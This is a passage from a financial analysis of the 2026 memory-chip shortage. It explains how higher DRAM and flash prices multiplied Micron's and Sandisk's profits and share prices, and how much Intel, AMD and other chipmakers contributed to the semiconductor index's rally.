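HBM was also a small part of the market by value. In December Micron estimated that the industry had sold about $35 billion of HBM in 2025 and that sales would grow about 40 percent a year. At that rate, sales would be roughly $49 billion in 2026, or about $12 billion a quarter. That would be 13 percent of the industry's DRAM revenue in the first quarter and 8 percent in the second.

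By the middle of 2026, manufacturers could earn much more by using the same factory capacity for conventional DRAM than for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A year earlier, HBM3E had cost a little over four times as much per bit as conventional DDR5 but used three times the wafer capacity per bit, so a wafer of HBM3E brought in about a third more revenue. Conventional DRAM prices then rose to more than four times their September 2025 level. If HBM3E prices had stayed the same, a wafer of conventional DRAM would have brought in roughly three times as much as a wafer of HBM3E by June 2026. The gap was probably smaller for the newer HBM4, which sells for more.

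Manufacturers could not simply switch back to conventional DRAM, because they had promised the HBM to customers. HBM therefore did a lot to cause the shortage by using wafers that could have made conventional DRAM, but most of the extra profit came from the conventional DRAM that manufacturers still made.

Micron's Cloud Memory unit sells HBM and also supplies the largest cloud companies, while its Mobile and Client unit sells memory for phones and PCs. In the quarter ending in May 2025, Cloud Memory had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) of 58 percent, against 24 percent for Mobile and Client. A year later, Mobile and Client had the higher margin, at 87 percent against 83 percent. Its revenue had risen from $3.3 billion to $11.5 billion, though it had shipped fewer bits in each of the last two quarters.

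### How higher prices multiplied Micron's profit

Micron's financial year ends around the end of August, so its quarters end in November, February, May and August. The figures below come from its results for the February quarter, published on 18 March (Micron, 2026), and the May quarter, published on 24 June (Micron, 2026). The margins and profits per share exclude share-based pay and a few smaller items, as analysts usually do.

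| Quarter ending | Revenue | Cost of goods sold | Gross margin | Profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $9.3 billion | $5.8 billion | 39.0% | $1.91 |
| November 2025 | $13.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 56.8% | $4.78 |
| February 2026 | $23.9 billion | $6.1 billion | 74.9% | $12.20 |
| May 2026 | $41.5 billion | $6.4 billion | 84.9% | $25.11 |
| August 2026 (Micron's forecast) | about $50 billion | about $7 billion | about 86% | about $31 |

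Micron's quarterly revenue rose by $32.2 billion in the year to May 2026, while the cost of making its chips rose by only $0.6 billion, so 98 percent of the extra revenue became gross profit. Nearly all of the recent growth came from higher prices. In the February quarter, Micron's DRAM prices rose by a mid-60s percentage and the volume it shipped rose by a mid-single-digit percentage. In the May quarter, prices rose by a low-60s percentage and volume by a low-single-digit percentage.

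Costs barely changed because running a memory factory takes about the same amount of money whatever its products sell for. Micron has already bought the machines and spreads their cost over several years as depreciation. Wages and electricity don't depend on the price of DRAM either. In the nine months to May, the company recorded $6.9 billion of depreciation and similar charges, compared with $18.5 billion of production costs, although some of the depreciation relates to research.

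For example, if a company sells 100 chips at $10 each and they cost $600 in total to make, its revenue is $1,000, its gross profit is $400 and its gross margin is 40 percent.

| Price per chip | Revenue | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1,000 | $600 | $400 | 40% |
| $20 | $2,000 | $600 | $1,400 | 70% |
| $30 | $3,000 | $600 | $2,400 | 80% |

If volume and costs stay the same, a company with a 40 percent gross margin that triples its price earns six times its old gross profit. The percentage change in gross profit equals the percentage change in price divided by the starting gross margin, so a 10 percent price increase raises that company's gross profit by 25 percent (10 ÷ 0.4). At Micron's 85 percent margin, the same increase raises gross profit by only about 12 percent, so most of the multiplying effect of price increases on profit was over by June 2026.

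Micron's revenue from DRAM rose 343 percent over the year to May, and its gross profit from DRAM rose 729 percent to $27.3 billion, according to Ansari and Garg (2026) in *Micron postQ*. Those figures imply a gross margin on DRAM of 87 percent, up from about 47 percent. Profit from flash memory, the other part of Micron's business, grew even faster, from a lower base.

Micron's operations brought in $25.4 billion in cash in the May quarter, close to its net profit of $28.2 billion. The main reason for the gap was that customers owed almost $14 billion more for recent deliveries than they had three months earlier. Such an increase is normal when the amount a company bills its customers nearly doubles.

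Micron's forecasts, like TrendForce's, were much too low. In December it told investors to expect earnings of $8.42 a share for the February quarter, and it earned $12.20. On 18 March it forecast revenue of $33.5 billion, a gross margin of 81 percent and earnings of $19.15 a share for the May quarter. That was about ten times what it had earned per share in the same quarter of 2025, but actual earnings per share were 31 percent higher than the forecast, and revenue was 24 percent higher. When Micron issued the March forecast, investors across the market were worried about the war, and the chip index did not reach its low until 12 days later.

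### Higher profits or a higher multiple

Micron's quarterly profit rose more than its share price over the 12 months to June 2026, so the ratio of its share price to its quarterly profit fell by 29 percent, according to the earlier calculation from Axios' figures. This comparison favors the view that profit explains the rise in the share price, because profit was growing so fast that the latest quarter was far above the average of the quarters before it. Measuring profit over a longer period, or the share price over a shorter one, gives a different answer.

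| Period | Measure of profit per share | Profit | Share price | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months to 30 June | Latest quarter | × 13.1 | × 9.4 | × 0.71 |
| 12 months to 30 June | First nine months of the financial year | × 8.7 | × 9.4 | × 1.07 |
| 18 March to just before the June results | Micron's forecast for the next quarter | × 1.6 | × 2.3 | × 1.4 |
| 18 March to mid-June | Analysts' forecast for the year to August 2027 | × 1.2 | × 2.0 | × 1.6 |

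The second row compares $41.40 a share for the nine months to May 2026 with $4.75 a year earlier, both under standard accounting rules. The multiple hardly changed on that measure.

The last two rows cover the spring rally, when a higher multiple contributed much more to the rise in the share price than in the earlier rows. Micron closed at $461.73 on 18 March, according to Parameter, and at $1,048.51 shortly before its June results, according to Lichtenberg. Micron's profit forecast for the following quarter rose from $19.15 to $31.00 a share between the two sets of results. By the logarithmic method, higher profit accounts for 59 percent of the rise in the share price and a higher multiple for 41 percent.

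The multiple accounts for more of the rise in the share price when it is based on analysts' forecasts. Otto reports that the average profit forecast for the financial year ending in August 2027 rose from $90 a share in March to $112 in mid-June, when the shares cost 8.3 times that forecast, which implies a price of about $930. In March they cost 5.1 times the forecast at the time. On these figures, the higher profit forecast accounts for 31 percent of the rise and the higher multiple for 69 percent.

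The second estimate understates how much of the gain came from profits, because analysts were slow to raise their forecasts. After the June results, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley raised his forecast for the same financial year by 40 percent, to $168. Investors who expected this in May were paying for higher profits, but the calculation counts their purchases as a higher multiple. Profits probably account for between a third and three fifths of the gain from March to June.

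Micron had the fastest-growing profits among the largest American chipmakers, but these figures show that its stock did not rise on profits alone during the spring. In March investors were paying very little for each dollar that analysts expected Micron to earn, and by June they were paying a more ordinary price. The figures cover only one company and run five or six weeks beyond Burry's warning of 8 May.

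### Why a multiple of eight can be cheap or expensive

At the end of June, Micron's shares cost about eight times the profit forecast for the next 12 months, compared with 26 times for the chip index and 100 times for Intel, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Chip Stocks' Best Quarter Ever Is Ending With Some Wild Swings* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. The shares were a bargain if Micron's profits lasted, but Bloomberg reported that some professionals took the low multiple as a warning that profits had peaked.

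Several banks argued that Micron was a bargain. Vivek Arya of Bank of America thought it deserved a multiple of 12 to 15, compared with a historical range of 8 to 10. He cited continued AI demand, large cash flows and a new type of long-term agreement. In *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), TechInsights also expected such agreements to make the industry less volatile.

Micron announced in June that it had signed 16 long-term supply agreements. The seven with large and medium-sized customers typically run from 2026 to the end of 2030, and the nine with smaller customers in the car industry generally last three years. Customers have to pay for an agreed volume whether or not they take it. They have committed $22 billion as security, including about $18 billion in cash deposits that Micron will return later in the term. The largest agreements cap prices at about the market level of the second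 quarter of 2026. They also set a minimum price, which Micron said would keep its gross margin on these sales well above the peak of any past cycle. The highest past peak was in the low 60s, in percentage terms.

The floor covered only a small part of Micron's revenue. Fourteen of the agreements guaranteed about $100 billion by 2030, or some $22 billion a year. That was about 11 percent of the $200 billion annual rate implied by Micron's forecast for the August quarter. Micron expected to earn well above the minimum and planned to bring about half of its revenue under such agreements. But a promise to pay above the market price has never been tested on this scale, and large customers would have good reason to renegotiate in a glut.

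The agreements also can't explain much of the rally to 8 May. Micron had announced its first five-year agreement in March, but at the end of May the guaranteed revenue was just over $5 billion. Nearly all of the $100 billion came from agreements Micron signed in the four weeks before its June results.

Investors who paid eight times annual profit for Micron were already assuming, by a rough calculation, that most of its peak profit would last. If a company earned the same amount forever and gave all of it to shareholders, an investor who required a return of 10 percent a year would pay ten times annual profit. The same investor would pay eight times if profit stayed at its peak for three years and then fell permanently by about 27 percent. Micron was reinvesting much of its profit in new factories, so in practice investors who paid eight times were assuming somewhat better prospects than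 this.

A return to 2025 conditions would be far worse than a fall of 27 percent. If Micron sold 20 percent more memory than in the May quarter of 2025, at that quarter's average price but with 2026 costs, its quarterly revenue would be about $11 billion instead of $41 billion. Profit per share would be a little over $2 instead of $25, or about $9 a year, and a share price of $1,048.51 would be more than 110 times that annual profit. If the same investor expected three more years of peak profit and then a return to $9 a share, the shares would be worth only about three times peak profit.

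A multiple of eight therefore meant that investors were allowing for some decline in profit, but not another 2023. They assumed that Micron would keep most of an increase in profit that had taken only a year. Whether that was reasonable depended on how long the shortage would last. Micron expected the shortage to continue beyond 2027, with supply improving gradually in 2028.

There were already signs that high prices were having their usual effect of encouraging producers to invest and buyers to economise. In December Micron had planned to invest about $20 billion in its 2026 financial year. By June the figure was $27 billion, with much more planned for the following year. Micron estimated that server makers were adding slightly less memory to each server than it had expected, so that they could ship more servers. Arya, who recommended the shares, warned that expensive memory acted like a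 tax on data centres. He estimated that memory made up about 35 percent of spending on AI infrastructure, a figure between the estimates of SemiAnalysis and TrendForce, and thought that makers of phones and cars might buy less.

Investors were cautious because Micron's profits had fallen sharply after its two previous peaks. The company earned $14.1 billion in its 2018 financial year, a record at the time, but only $2.7 billion two years later. It earned $8.7 billion in 2022 and then made a loss. In the May quarter of 2026 alone, it earned twice as much as in all of 2018. That might support the banks' argument that this boom was different in kind, but it also meant that profits could fall much further.

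In both earlier cycles the share price fell before profits did. The shares peaked in late spring 2018, at only about five times that year's profit, while quarterly profit kept rising until August. By the end of December the shares had lost roughly half their value. In 2022 they peaked in January, several months before quarterly profit did. An investor who waited for a bad quarter would have sold too late both times, and one who bought in the spring of 2018 because the price was low relative to profit would have lost money over the rest of the year. Kai Wu of the fund manager Sparkline Capital told Bloomberg that peak earnings in this industry "are only visible in hindsight", as Herald Business reported in June. Investors could take record results like Micron's as confirmation that the shortage was real, but could not use them to predict how many more such quarters would follow.

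## Sandisk and the shortage of flash memory

Sandisk's shares rose even more than Micron's. They set an all-time high in early May 2026, and by 27 May they were about 570 percent higher than at the end of 2025. Micron's shares ended 2025 at about $285 and had gained about 270 percent by the eve of its June results. Sandisk depends entirely on NAND flash, which had been a poor business a year earlier.

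### A spin-off in the middle of a slump

Until 21 February 2025 Sandisk was part of Western Digital, an American maker of hard drives. Western Digital gave its shareholders one Sandisk share for every three Western Digital shares they held and kept 19.9 percent of Sandisk to sell later. Sandisk borrowed $2 billion and paid $1.5 billion to Western Digital, according to Sandisk's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the American securities regulator.

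Sandisk became an independent company when the flash memory market was weak. Average flash prices fell 15 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and the volume shipped fell 7 percent, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Inference AI Driving Structural Shifts in High-Capacity Storage*. In its first results after becoming independent, Sandisk wrote $1.8 billion off the value of its business. It would have made a small loss even without the write-down.

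Sandisk sells SSDs to data centres, flash storage to makers of PCs, phones, cars and game consoles, and memory cards and portable drives to consumers. It shares its chip factories in Japan with Kioxia, a Japanese manufacturer that sells its own flash. The factories barely appear on Sandisk's balance sheet, but at the start of April 2026 the company had $6.5 billion in commitments related to them.

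Sandisk (2026) valued the shares held by outside investors at $40.5 billion on 2 January, the first trading day of the year, which implies a price of about $275. After Sandisk reported results on 29 January, AlphaStreet (2026) put its market value at $79 billion, or about $535 a share. The share price had nearly doubled in a month, while the chip index rose 13 percent. On 22 May the shares traded at $1,512.82, according to MarketBeat's *Sandisk Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), and the company was worth about $224 billion.

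Sandisk's rise therefore started well before the chip index's. Measured logarithmically, almost two fifths of its gain between 2 January and 22 May came in January.

### Why flash ran short

The shortage began with hard drives, which cost less per bit than SSDs and hold much of the data in large data centres. In autumn 2025, cloud companies faced long waits for hard drives and switched some orders to SSDs. Sandisk was the first flash manufacturer to respond, raising prices by 10 percent, and Micron temporarily stopped quoting prices, according to I-Connect007's *NAND Flash Prices to Rise 5–10% in 4Q25*.

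The cloud companies mostly wanted drives with QLC flash, which stores four bits in each memory cell, compared with three in the more common TLC flash. QLC is slower and wears out sooner but costs less per bit, which makes it the closest substitute for a hard drive. Manufacturers were moving towards single QLC drives that hold 122 or 245 terabytes, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (2026).

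Inference added to the demand, partly because models' working records of conversations can spill over onto SSDs. Many AI systems also search large collections of documents before they answer, and hard drives are too slow for this when a user is waiting. David Goeckeler, Sandisk's chief executive, told investors on 30 April that flash was the only economical way to store so much data and still reach it quickly.

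Goeckeler had an interest in saying so, but customers were buying on that scale. The five largest sellers of enterprise SSDs, the drives used in servers, doubled their revenue in the second quarter to $37.6 billion, according to TrendForce's *Higher Prices and Shipments Drive Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors' Revenue* (2026). That was about 48 percent of all flash revenue, and Counterpoint Research's *SanDisk Investor Day* (2026) gives the same share.

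Manufacturers did little to increase supply. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both DRAM and flash, and in early 2026 they expected to earn more from DRAM. TrendForce reported in February that memory makers were converting some of their flash production lines to DRAM even though flash orders far exceeded what they could produce. *Combined Revenue of Top Five Global NAND Flash Suppliers Rose by 83.7%* (TrendForce, 2026) forecast virtually no new flash capacity in 2026. Manufacturers could still increase output, but only gradually, through upgrades that stack more layers of memory cells on each wafer.

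In March, TrendForce thought a meaningful expansion of capacity was unlikely before late 2027 or 2028. By the end of July, the expected date for major new capacity had moved to 2028–29, according to TrendForce News' *NAND's 2026 Playbook* (2026).

Sandisk had no DRAM business to fund, but it too was cautious about expanding. Its gross capital expenditure in the first quarter was $240 million, or 4 percent of revenue. On 30 April it announced plans to buy back up to $6 billion of its own shares. This restraint made sense after a slump and helped keep prices high. But it was partly a choice, and a large manufacturer such as Samsung could decide at any time to expand and take customers from the others.

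Some of the demand was stockpiling. In February, TrendForce mentioned that buyers were building up stocks of enterprise SSDs. In July, its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) reported that PC makers had bought aggressively in the first half of the year and were now resisting further price increases. Server makers were also accumulating SSDs because they could not get enough CPUs to finish the machines.

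### Flash prices roughly tripled in two quarters

On 2 February TrendForce forecast that flash contract prices would rise 55–60 percent in the first quarter. On 31 March it forecast a further rise of 70–75 percent in the second. Compounded, the two increases would bring prices to 2.6 to 2.8 times their level at the end of 2025.

That range is too low, because TrendForce had raised its first-quarter forecast before it published the one for the second quarter. It first raised the forecast from 33–38 percent to 55–60 percent, then to 85–90 percent on 3 March. With the March figure, prices would have reached 3.1 to 3.3 times their starting level by the middle of the year.

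A rough estimate from revenue suggests that flash prices probably about tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The five largest manufacturers' flash revenue rose 83.7 percent in the first quarter and 77 percent in the second, according to TrendForce's *Combined Revenue of Top Five NAND Flash Brands Rises 77% QoQ* (2026), so it reached 3.25 times its level in late 2025. If they shipped the same volume throughout, the average price rose by the same factor. If volume grew 10 percent over the half-year, the average price rose to just under 3 times its old level. A shift towards server drives would also raise the average, even if the price of each product stayed the same.

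Conventional DRAM prices rose by almost the same amount over the same six months. The flash shortage was not much worse for customers than the DRAM shortage, so the size of the price increase cannot explain why Sandisk's shares did so much better than Micron's.

### What the higher prices did to Sandisk's profit

The table combines figures from Sandisk's January results (Sandisk, 2026), April results (Sandisk, 2026) and August results. Margins and profits per share exclude share-based pay and some one-off items.

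| Quarter ending | Revenue | Share from data centres | Gross margin | Profit per share | Earlier forecast of profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | $1.7 billion | 12% | 22.7% | −$0.30 | |
| 3 October 2025 | $2.3 billion | 12% | 29.9% | $1.22 | |
| 2 January 2026 | $3.0 billion | 15% | 51.1% | $6.20 | $3.49 (analysts) |
| 3 April 2026 | $5.95 billion | 25% | 78.4% | $23.41 | $12–14 (Sandisk) |
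| 3 July 2026 | $9.0 billion | | | $39.25 | $30–33 (Sandisk) |

The analysts' forecast comes from SiliconANGLE's *Sandisk, Western Digital beat expectations* (2026), which also reported that Sandisk's shares rose more than 12 percent in late trading on 29 January. Under standard accounting rules, Sandisk's net profit was $803 million in the quarter to 2 January and $3.6 billion in the next quarter. In April the company forecast revenue of $7.75–8.25 billion and a gross margin of 79–81 percent for the quarter to July.

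Higher prices account for all of Sandisk's growth in the quarter to April. Revenue rose 97 percent from the previous quarter, although the number of bits shipped fell by a high-teens percentage. That implies that the average price per bit rose about 140 percent in three months. Luis Visoso, the finance chief, said that Sandisk had built up inventory for a new line of QLC server drives and for its new long-term customers. The company was therefore holding back some output during a shortage, though it planned to sell it soon.

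The average price per gigabyte was 248 percent higher than a year earlier, while the volume sold was flat. Production costs fell slightly, from $1.31 billion to $1.29 billion. As at Micron, costs hardly depended on selling prices, so the whole increase in revenue became gross profit.

AI data centres caused much of the shortage, but most of Sandisk's extra revenue came from other customers.

| Quarter to April 2026, compared with a year earlier | Price per gigabyte | Volume | Share of the extra revenue |
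|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | +186% | +160% | 30% |
| PCs, phones, cars and other devices | +343% | −10% | 64% |
| Consumer products | +139% | −40% | 6% |

Data centres bought much more flash, which left less for makers of PCs and phones. Those makers paid over four times as much per gigabyte and accounted for 62 percent of Sandisk's revenue in the quarter. They were also the customers most likely to cut back, because they sell to households that can put off buying a new laptop. By July TrendForce thought consumer-device makers had reached the limit of what they could afford, and expected flash contract prices to rise only 10–15 percent in the third quarter.

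### How the long-term agreements work

Goeckeler responded to the industry's booms and busts with long-term agreements that Sandisk calls its "new business model". By 30 April the company had signed five, the longest lasting five years. Customers commit to buying a set amount each quarter, and the total rises over the life of the contracts.

Prices are partly fixed and partly variable. The fixed part is larger in the early quarters, and the variable part grows later. The variable part follows market prices between a floor and a ceiling, as TrendForce News reported in August. Sandisk gives up some of the gain from further price increases in return for protection against a collapse in prices.

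The three agreements that Sandisk signed before 3 April guaranteed at least $41.6 billion of revenue. About 15 percent of that, or $6.2 billion, was due in the first 12 months. Sandisk's forecast for the quarter to July implied revenue of about $32 billion a year, so the $6.2 billion was roughly a fifth of sales at that rate.

Customers also backed the five agreements with more than $11 billion in financial guarantees, made up of prepayments and instruments managed by outside financial institutions. Sandisk had received only $0.4 billion in prepayments by 3 April. If a customer misses a quarterly purchase, Sandisk can claim compensation from the guarantee immediately, according to TrendForce News' *SanDisk Long-Term Deals Gain Scale* (2026). Older supply agreements in the industry relied largely on mutual trust, and customers could often get out of them when prices fell.

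The guarantees covered at most about a quarter of the promised purchases, so if prices fell far enough, a customer could save money by forfeiting its guarantee and buying elsewhere. Suppose a customer has put up $2.5 billion and still has to buy $10 billion of flash at the floor price. If the market price is 20 percent below the floor, the same flash would cost $8 billion elsewhere, and the customer would lose $0.5 billion overall by breaking the contract. If the market price is 40 percent below the floor, the flash would cost $6 billion elsewhere, and the customer would save $1.5 billion overall, unless Sandisk could recover more in court.

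Customers are less tempted to break a contract as it nears its end, because the guarantee stays in place while the remaining purchases shrink. A large customer would also hesitate to break with one of only five big suppliers. Still, Sandisk warned in its Form 10-Q that the guarantees might not fully make up for lost revenue.

By August Sandisk had signed ten agreements with eight customers. The agreements guaranteed it $93.9 billion even if prices fell to the minimum they set, and covered about half of its planned output for the financial year to mid-2027 and two thirds for the following year. Sandisk did not publish the minimum prices, but a very rough estimate puts them almost 30 percent below the average price of April to June 2026. This assumes that its output grows 15 percent a year and that the agreements cover two thirds of it until mid-2030, in which case the flash they cover would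 bring in about $130 billion at that average price.

A company with revenue of $100 and production costs of $20 earns a gross profit of $80. If all its prices fall 70 percent, which would take Sandisk roughly back to early 2025, gross profit drops to $10. If long-term agreements cover half of its output and limit the price drop on that half to 30 percent, revenue is $50 and gross profit is $30. That is three times the profit without the agreements, but still more than 60 percent below the original $80. The agreements would probably keep Sandisk out of losses in a slump of that size if customers honoured them.

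In August Sandisk set a gross margin target of about 80 percent for its 2028 to 2030 financial years. TrendForce was less confident about flash. Its *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026) lists a July report that forecast a DRAM shortage in 2027 alongside an oversupply of flash.

Sandisk announced its first contracts, worth $42 billion, on 30 April, so they could have contributed to the last week of the rally to 8 May. Most of Micron's agreements came too late to affect it.

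### Profit explains most of the gain

How Sandisk's gain is split depends on how much investors already knew at the start of January. The latest results at that time covered the quarter to 3 October, when Sandisk earned only $1.22 a share. The next quarter, which was much better, ended on 2 January, but investors did not see the figures for another four weeks.

| Period | Measure of profit per share | Profit | Share price | Multiple |
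|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January to 22 May | Latest published quarter ($1.22 to $23.41) | × 19 | × 5.5 | × 0.3 |
| 2 January to 22 May | Forecast for the next results ($3.49 to $31.50) | × 9.0 | × 5.5 | × 0.6 |
| 2 January to 22 May | Latest completed quarter ($6.20 to $23.41) | × 3.8 | × 5.5 | × 1.5 |
| Late January to 22 May | Sandisk's forecast for the next quarter ($13.00 to $31.50) | × 2.4 | × 2.8 | × 1.2 |

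The first two rows exaggerate the growth in profit. Flash prices were already rising quickly in December, so many investors must have expected more than the analysts' $3.49. The third row assumes investors had predicted the result exactly, and profit still accounts for 78 percent of the rise by the logarithmic method.

The last row is the fairest comparison because it uses Sandisk's own forecasts for both the start and the end of the period. On this measure, profit accounts for about 85 percent of the gain, or about 95 percent if AlphaStreet's market value does not include the 12 percent jump after the January results. On similar measures, profit accounted for only a third to three fifths of Micron's rise between March and June.

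Sandisk's shares were still risky in May despite their low multiple. At $1,512.82, they cost 12 times the annual profit implied by the company's forecast. On 2 January they had looked expensive at 56 times the annualized profit of the latest published quarter, but that price turned out to be less than three times the annualized profit of the quarter to April. A low multiple can likewise become a high one if profits fall. Sandisk's production and operating costs were 29 percent of revenue in the quarter to April, so a fall of about 71 percent in its selling prices would have wiped out its operating profit and undone one year's price increase.

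### Why Sandisk rose more than Micron

Sandisk's profit margins started much lower than Micron's. In the last quarter each company reported before the end of 2025, Sandisk's gross margin was 29.9 percent and Micron's was 56.8 percent. With costs unchanged, a 10 percent price increase would have added about 33 percent to Sandisk's gross profit and 18 percent to Micron's. It would also have nearly doubled Sandisk's operating profit, which was $245 million on revenue of $2.3 billion that quarter.

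Between the end of 2025 and late May, forecasts of the next quarter's profit rose by a factor of nine for Sandisk, from $3.49 to $31.50 a share, but only by a factor of 2.3 for Micron, from $8.42 to $19.15. Even if investors at the end of 2025 had already expected Sandisk to earn the $6.20 a share it later reported, its forecast profit would have risen fivefold.

Sandisk's shares rose more than Micron's, although Micron's had the larger increase in price relative to forecast profit. Sandisk's shares rose to 6.7 times their price at the end of 2025, and their multiple of forecast profit fell by about a quarter, or rose by about 30 percent if the starting forecast is $6.20. Micron's shares rose to 3.7 times their starting price by the eve of its June results. Its latest profit forecast was still $19.15, so its multiple rose by about 60 percent.

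Sandisk's size probably played a smaller part. At the start of the year it was worth about an eighth as much as Micron, so the same amount of new money could have moved its price further. Its business was also more concentrated in flash. Micron's flash revenue equalled Sandisk's in the first quarter and overtook it in the second, at $11.9 billion against $9.0 billion, but Micron's DRAM revenue was three times larger than its flash revenue, so good news about flash made much less difference to Micron.

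Index funds are a weak explanation for the rise in Sandisk's shares. They have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index they track, but Sandisk joined the S&P 500 in November 2025, before the rally, and a one-off purchase could hardly have raised the price more than sixfold. Western Digital was also adding to the supply of Sandisk shares. In February it disposed of another 5.8 million, about 4 percent of Sandisk.

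Some investors may have bought Sandisk because it was already rising. The shares gained 16.6 percent on 8 May, more than a week after the company published its results and forecast. Profit explains most of Sandisk's gain over the year, but it is a poor explanation for that day's jump.

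## Intel, AMD and Nvidia: the chipmakers outside memory

Sandisk's rise added nothing to the chip index, because Sandisk was not a member. Stock Analysis' *Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF (SOXQ)* (2026) lists the 25 largest holdings of a fund that tracks the index, as of 24 April. Micron, at 7.4 percent of the fund, is the only large memory maker on the list. Most of the index's rise must therefore have come from companies that make other chips or chipmaking equipment.

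### What each company added

| Company | Gain, 1 January to 8 May | Gain, April to June | Weight on 24 April | Estimated share of the index's rise to 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 238% | 216% | 5.6% | 13% |
| Micron | 162% | | 7.4% | 14% |
| AMD | more than 100% | 186% | 5.3% | at least 7% |
| Lam Research | about 73% | more than 100% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Broadcom | 24% | 22% | 10.2% | 4% |
| Nvidia | 15% | 15% | 10.8% | 3% |
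| The other 24 members | about 62% on average | | 57% | 54% |

The 8 May prices come from *Semiconductor Fundamental Research Report* (2026). The starting prices for Intel and Broadcom are calculated from their gains for the year, as reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intel Slumps 7%, AMD and NVIDIA Slide 4% in Chipmaker Selloff* (2026) and by Finviz, respectively. Lam started the year at almost $170, according to MarketBeat (2026). CNBC's *Wall Street sees ‘changing of the guard in AI’* (2026) reported Nvidia's gain and said that AMD had more than doubled. The estimate for AMD assumes that it exactly doubled.

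The last column is each company's weight times the logarithm of its price increase, divided by the logarithm of the index's increase. The results are approximate because the weights changed during the year, but the weights used are from 24 April, well inside the steep part of the rally. If Intel entered the spring at the index's 4 percent cap, its daily prices imply that it contributed 14 percent of the rise after 31 March, close to the 13 percent in the table.

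Micron accounted for about a seventh of the index's rise. Without it, the index would still have gained about 60 percent. Intel contributed almost as much as Micron and more than four times as much as Nvidia, although Nvidia had nearly twice Intel's weight in the index.

The 24 other companies are the most useful for judging whether a few stocks drove the index's rise. They gained about 62 percent on average, almost as much as the index itself. They include Marvell, which makes networking and custom chips for data centres, and Texas Instruments, whose chips control power and read sensors in cars, factory equipment and many other products. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners said AI demand started with Nvidia and Broadcom and then spread to other kinds of chip, according to Benzinga's *NVIDIA Started The AI Rally* (2026).

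### Why data centres needed more processors

Intel and AMD are the two main makers of server CPUs. For several years investors had focused far more on AI accelerators, because most AI spending went to them. The new argument for CPUs was that AI agents create extra work for ordinary servers.

AMD (2026) told analysts on 5 May that demand was growing for three kinds of server CPU: those that do general computing, those that feed data to accelerators and coordinate them, and those that run the tasks that agents start. An operator that moves from one CPU for every eight accelerators to one for every four needs twice as many CPUs for the same number of accelerators. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and its finance chief, David Zinsner, said on the company's results call that the ratio was moving back towards CPUs (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*).

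AMD also doubled its 2030 forecast for the server CPU market. In November 2025 it had expected sales to grow about 18 percent a year, to about $60 billion. It now expected growth of more than 35 percent a year, to over $120 billion. Bank of America, whose estimate CNBC quoted that week, still expected $60 billion in 2030, up from $27 billion in 2025. Both forecasts start from about the same level, so the difference comes entirely from assumptions about how much computing AI agents will need.

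Intel and AMD benefit if investors believe the higher figure, but Microsoft and other buyers were also short of CPUs. Tan and Zinsner said Intel's first-quarter revenue would have been "meaningfully higher" if the company could have met demand.

The two companies' results show how much this was worth so far.

| January to March 2026, compared with a year earlier | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.6 billion (+7%) | $10.3 billion (+38%) |
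| Data-centre revenue | $5.1 billion (+22%) | $5.8 billion (+57%) |
| Adjusted gross margin | 41% | 55% |
| Adjusted profit per share | $0.29 (+123%) | $1.37 (+43%) |
| Profit per share under standard rules | −$0.73 | $0.84 |
| Revenue forecast for April to June | $13.8–14.8 billion | $10.9–11.5 billion |
| Adjusted profit per share forecast for April to June | $0.20 | about $1.59 (implied) |

The figures come from the results Intel (2026) published on 23 April and AMD (2026) published on 5 May. AMD did not forecast profit per share, but its forecasts for revenue, margin, costs, tax and share count imply about $1.59.

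AMD's server CPU revenue rose by more than 50 percent, and the company expected growth of more than 70 percent in the next quarter. Part of this growth came at Intel's expense, since AMD said it was gaining market share faster than before. Intel expected the number of server CPUs sold across the industry to grow by a double-digit percentage in 2026, far below AMD's own growth.

The CPU shortage helped profits far less than the memory shortage did. Intel raised its prices, partly to cover higher costs, but still forecast that its gross margin would fall slightly to 39 percent in the second quarter. Micron's gross margin had reached 75 percent by February and was still rising. Memory from different makers is largely interchangeable and its price follows the market, so a shortage quickly raises what every large buyer pays. Intel's costs were also rising because it was starting production on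 a new manufacturing process, 18A, and early chips on any new process are expensive.

Expensive memory was a problem for both companies. Intel expected PC sales to fall by a low-double-digit percentage in 2026. AMD planned for lower PC shipments in the second half of the year and for its gaming revenue to drop more than 20 percent from the first half.

The CPU forecasts alone cannot justify Intel's and AMD's gains. Between the end of 2025 and 8 May, Intel's market value rose by about $440 billion and AMD's by at least $370 billion. AMD's new forecast raised the CPU market's expected annual sales in 2030 by $60 billion. If Intel and AMD won all of those extra sales and kept 31 percent as operating profit, as Intel's data-centre unit did in the first quarter, they would earn an extra $19 billion before tax in 2030. Their combined rise in market value was more than 40 times that amount. Some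 of the extra sales would also go to rival CPUs based on designs from the British company Arm, such as Amazon's Graviton. Investors must also have been paying for AMD's accelerators and Intel's factories.

### Intel's profits and Intel's prospects

Intel designs and makes chips. Its factory business, Intel Foundry, mainly supplies Intel, but the company wants it to make chips for others, as TSMC does.

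Intel's share price moved long before its results did.

| Date | Intel's share price | News |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | −17.0% | Intel had forecast no adjusted profit for the first quarter |
| 31 March to 13 April | +58% in nine trading days | Hopes of peace with Iran lifted all stocks on the first day |
| 17 to 30 April | about +37% | First-quarter results on 23 April |
| 5 May | +13% | Bloomberg reported talks with Apple |
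| 8 May | +13.9% | The Wall Street Journal reported a preliminary agreement with Apple |

The prices up to 17 April come from Stock Alarm's *Historical prices* (2026). Intel also jumped 11.7 percent on 21 January and 11 percent on 28 January, but was back near $44 by the end of March. The nine-day run in April included gains of 8.8 percent on the 1st and 11.4 percent on the 8th.

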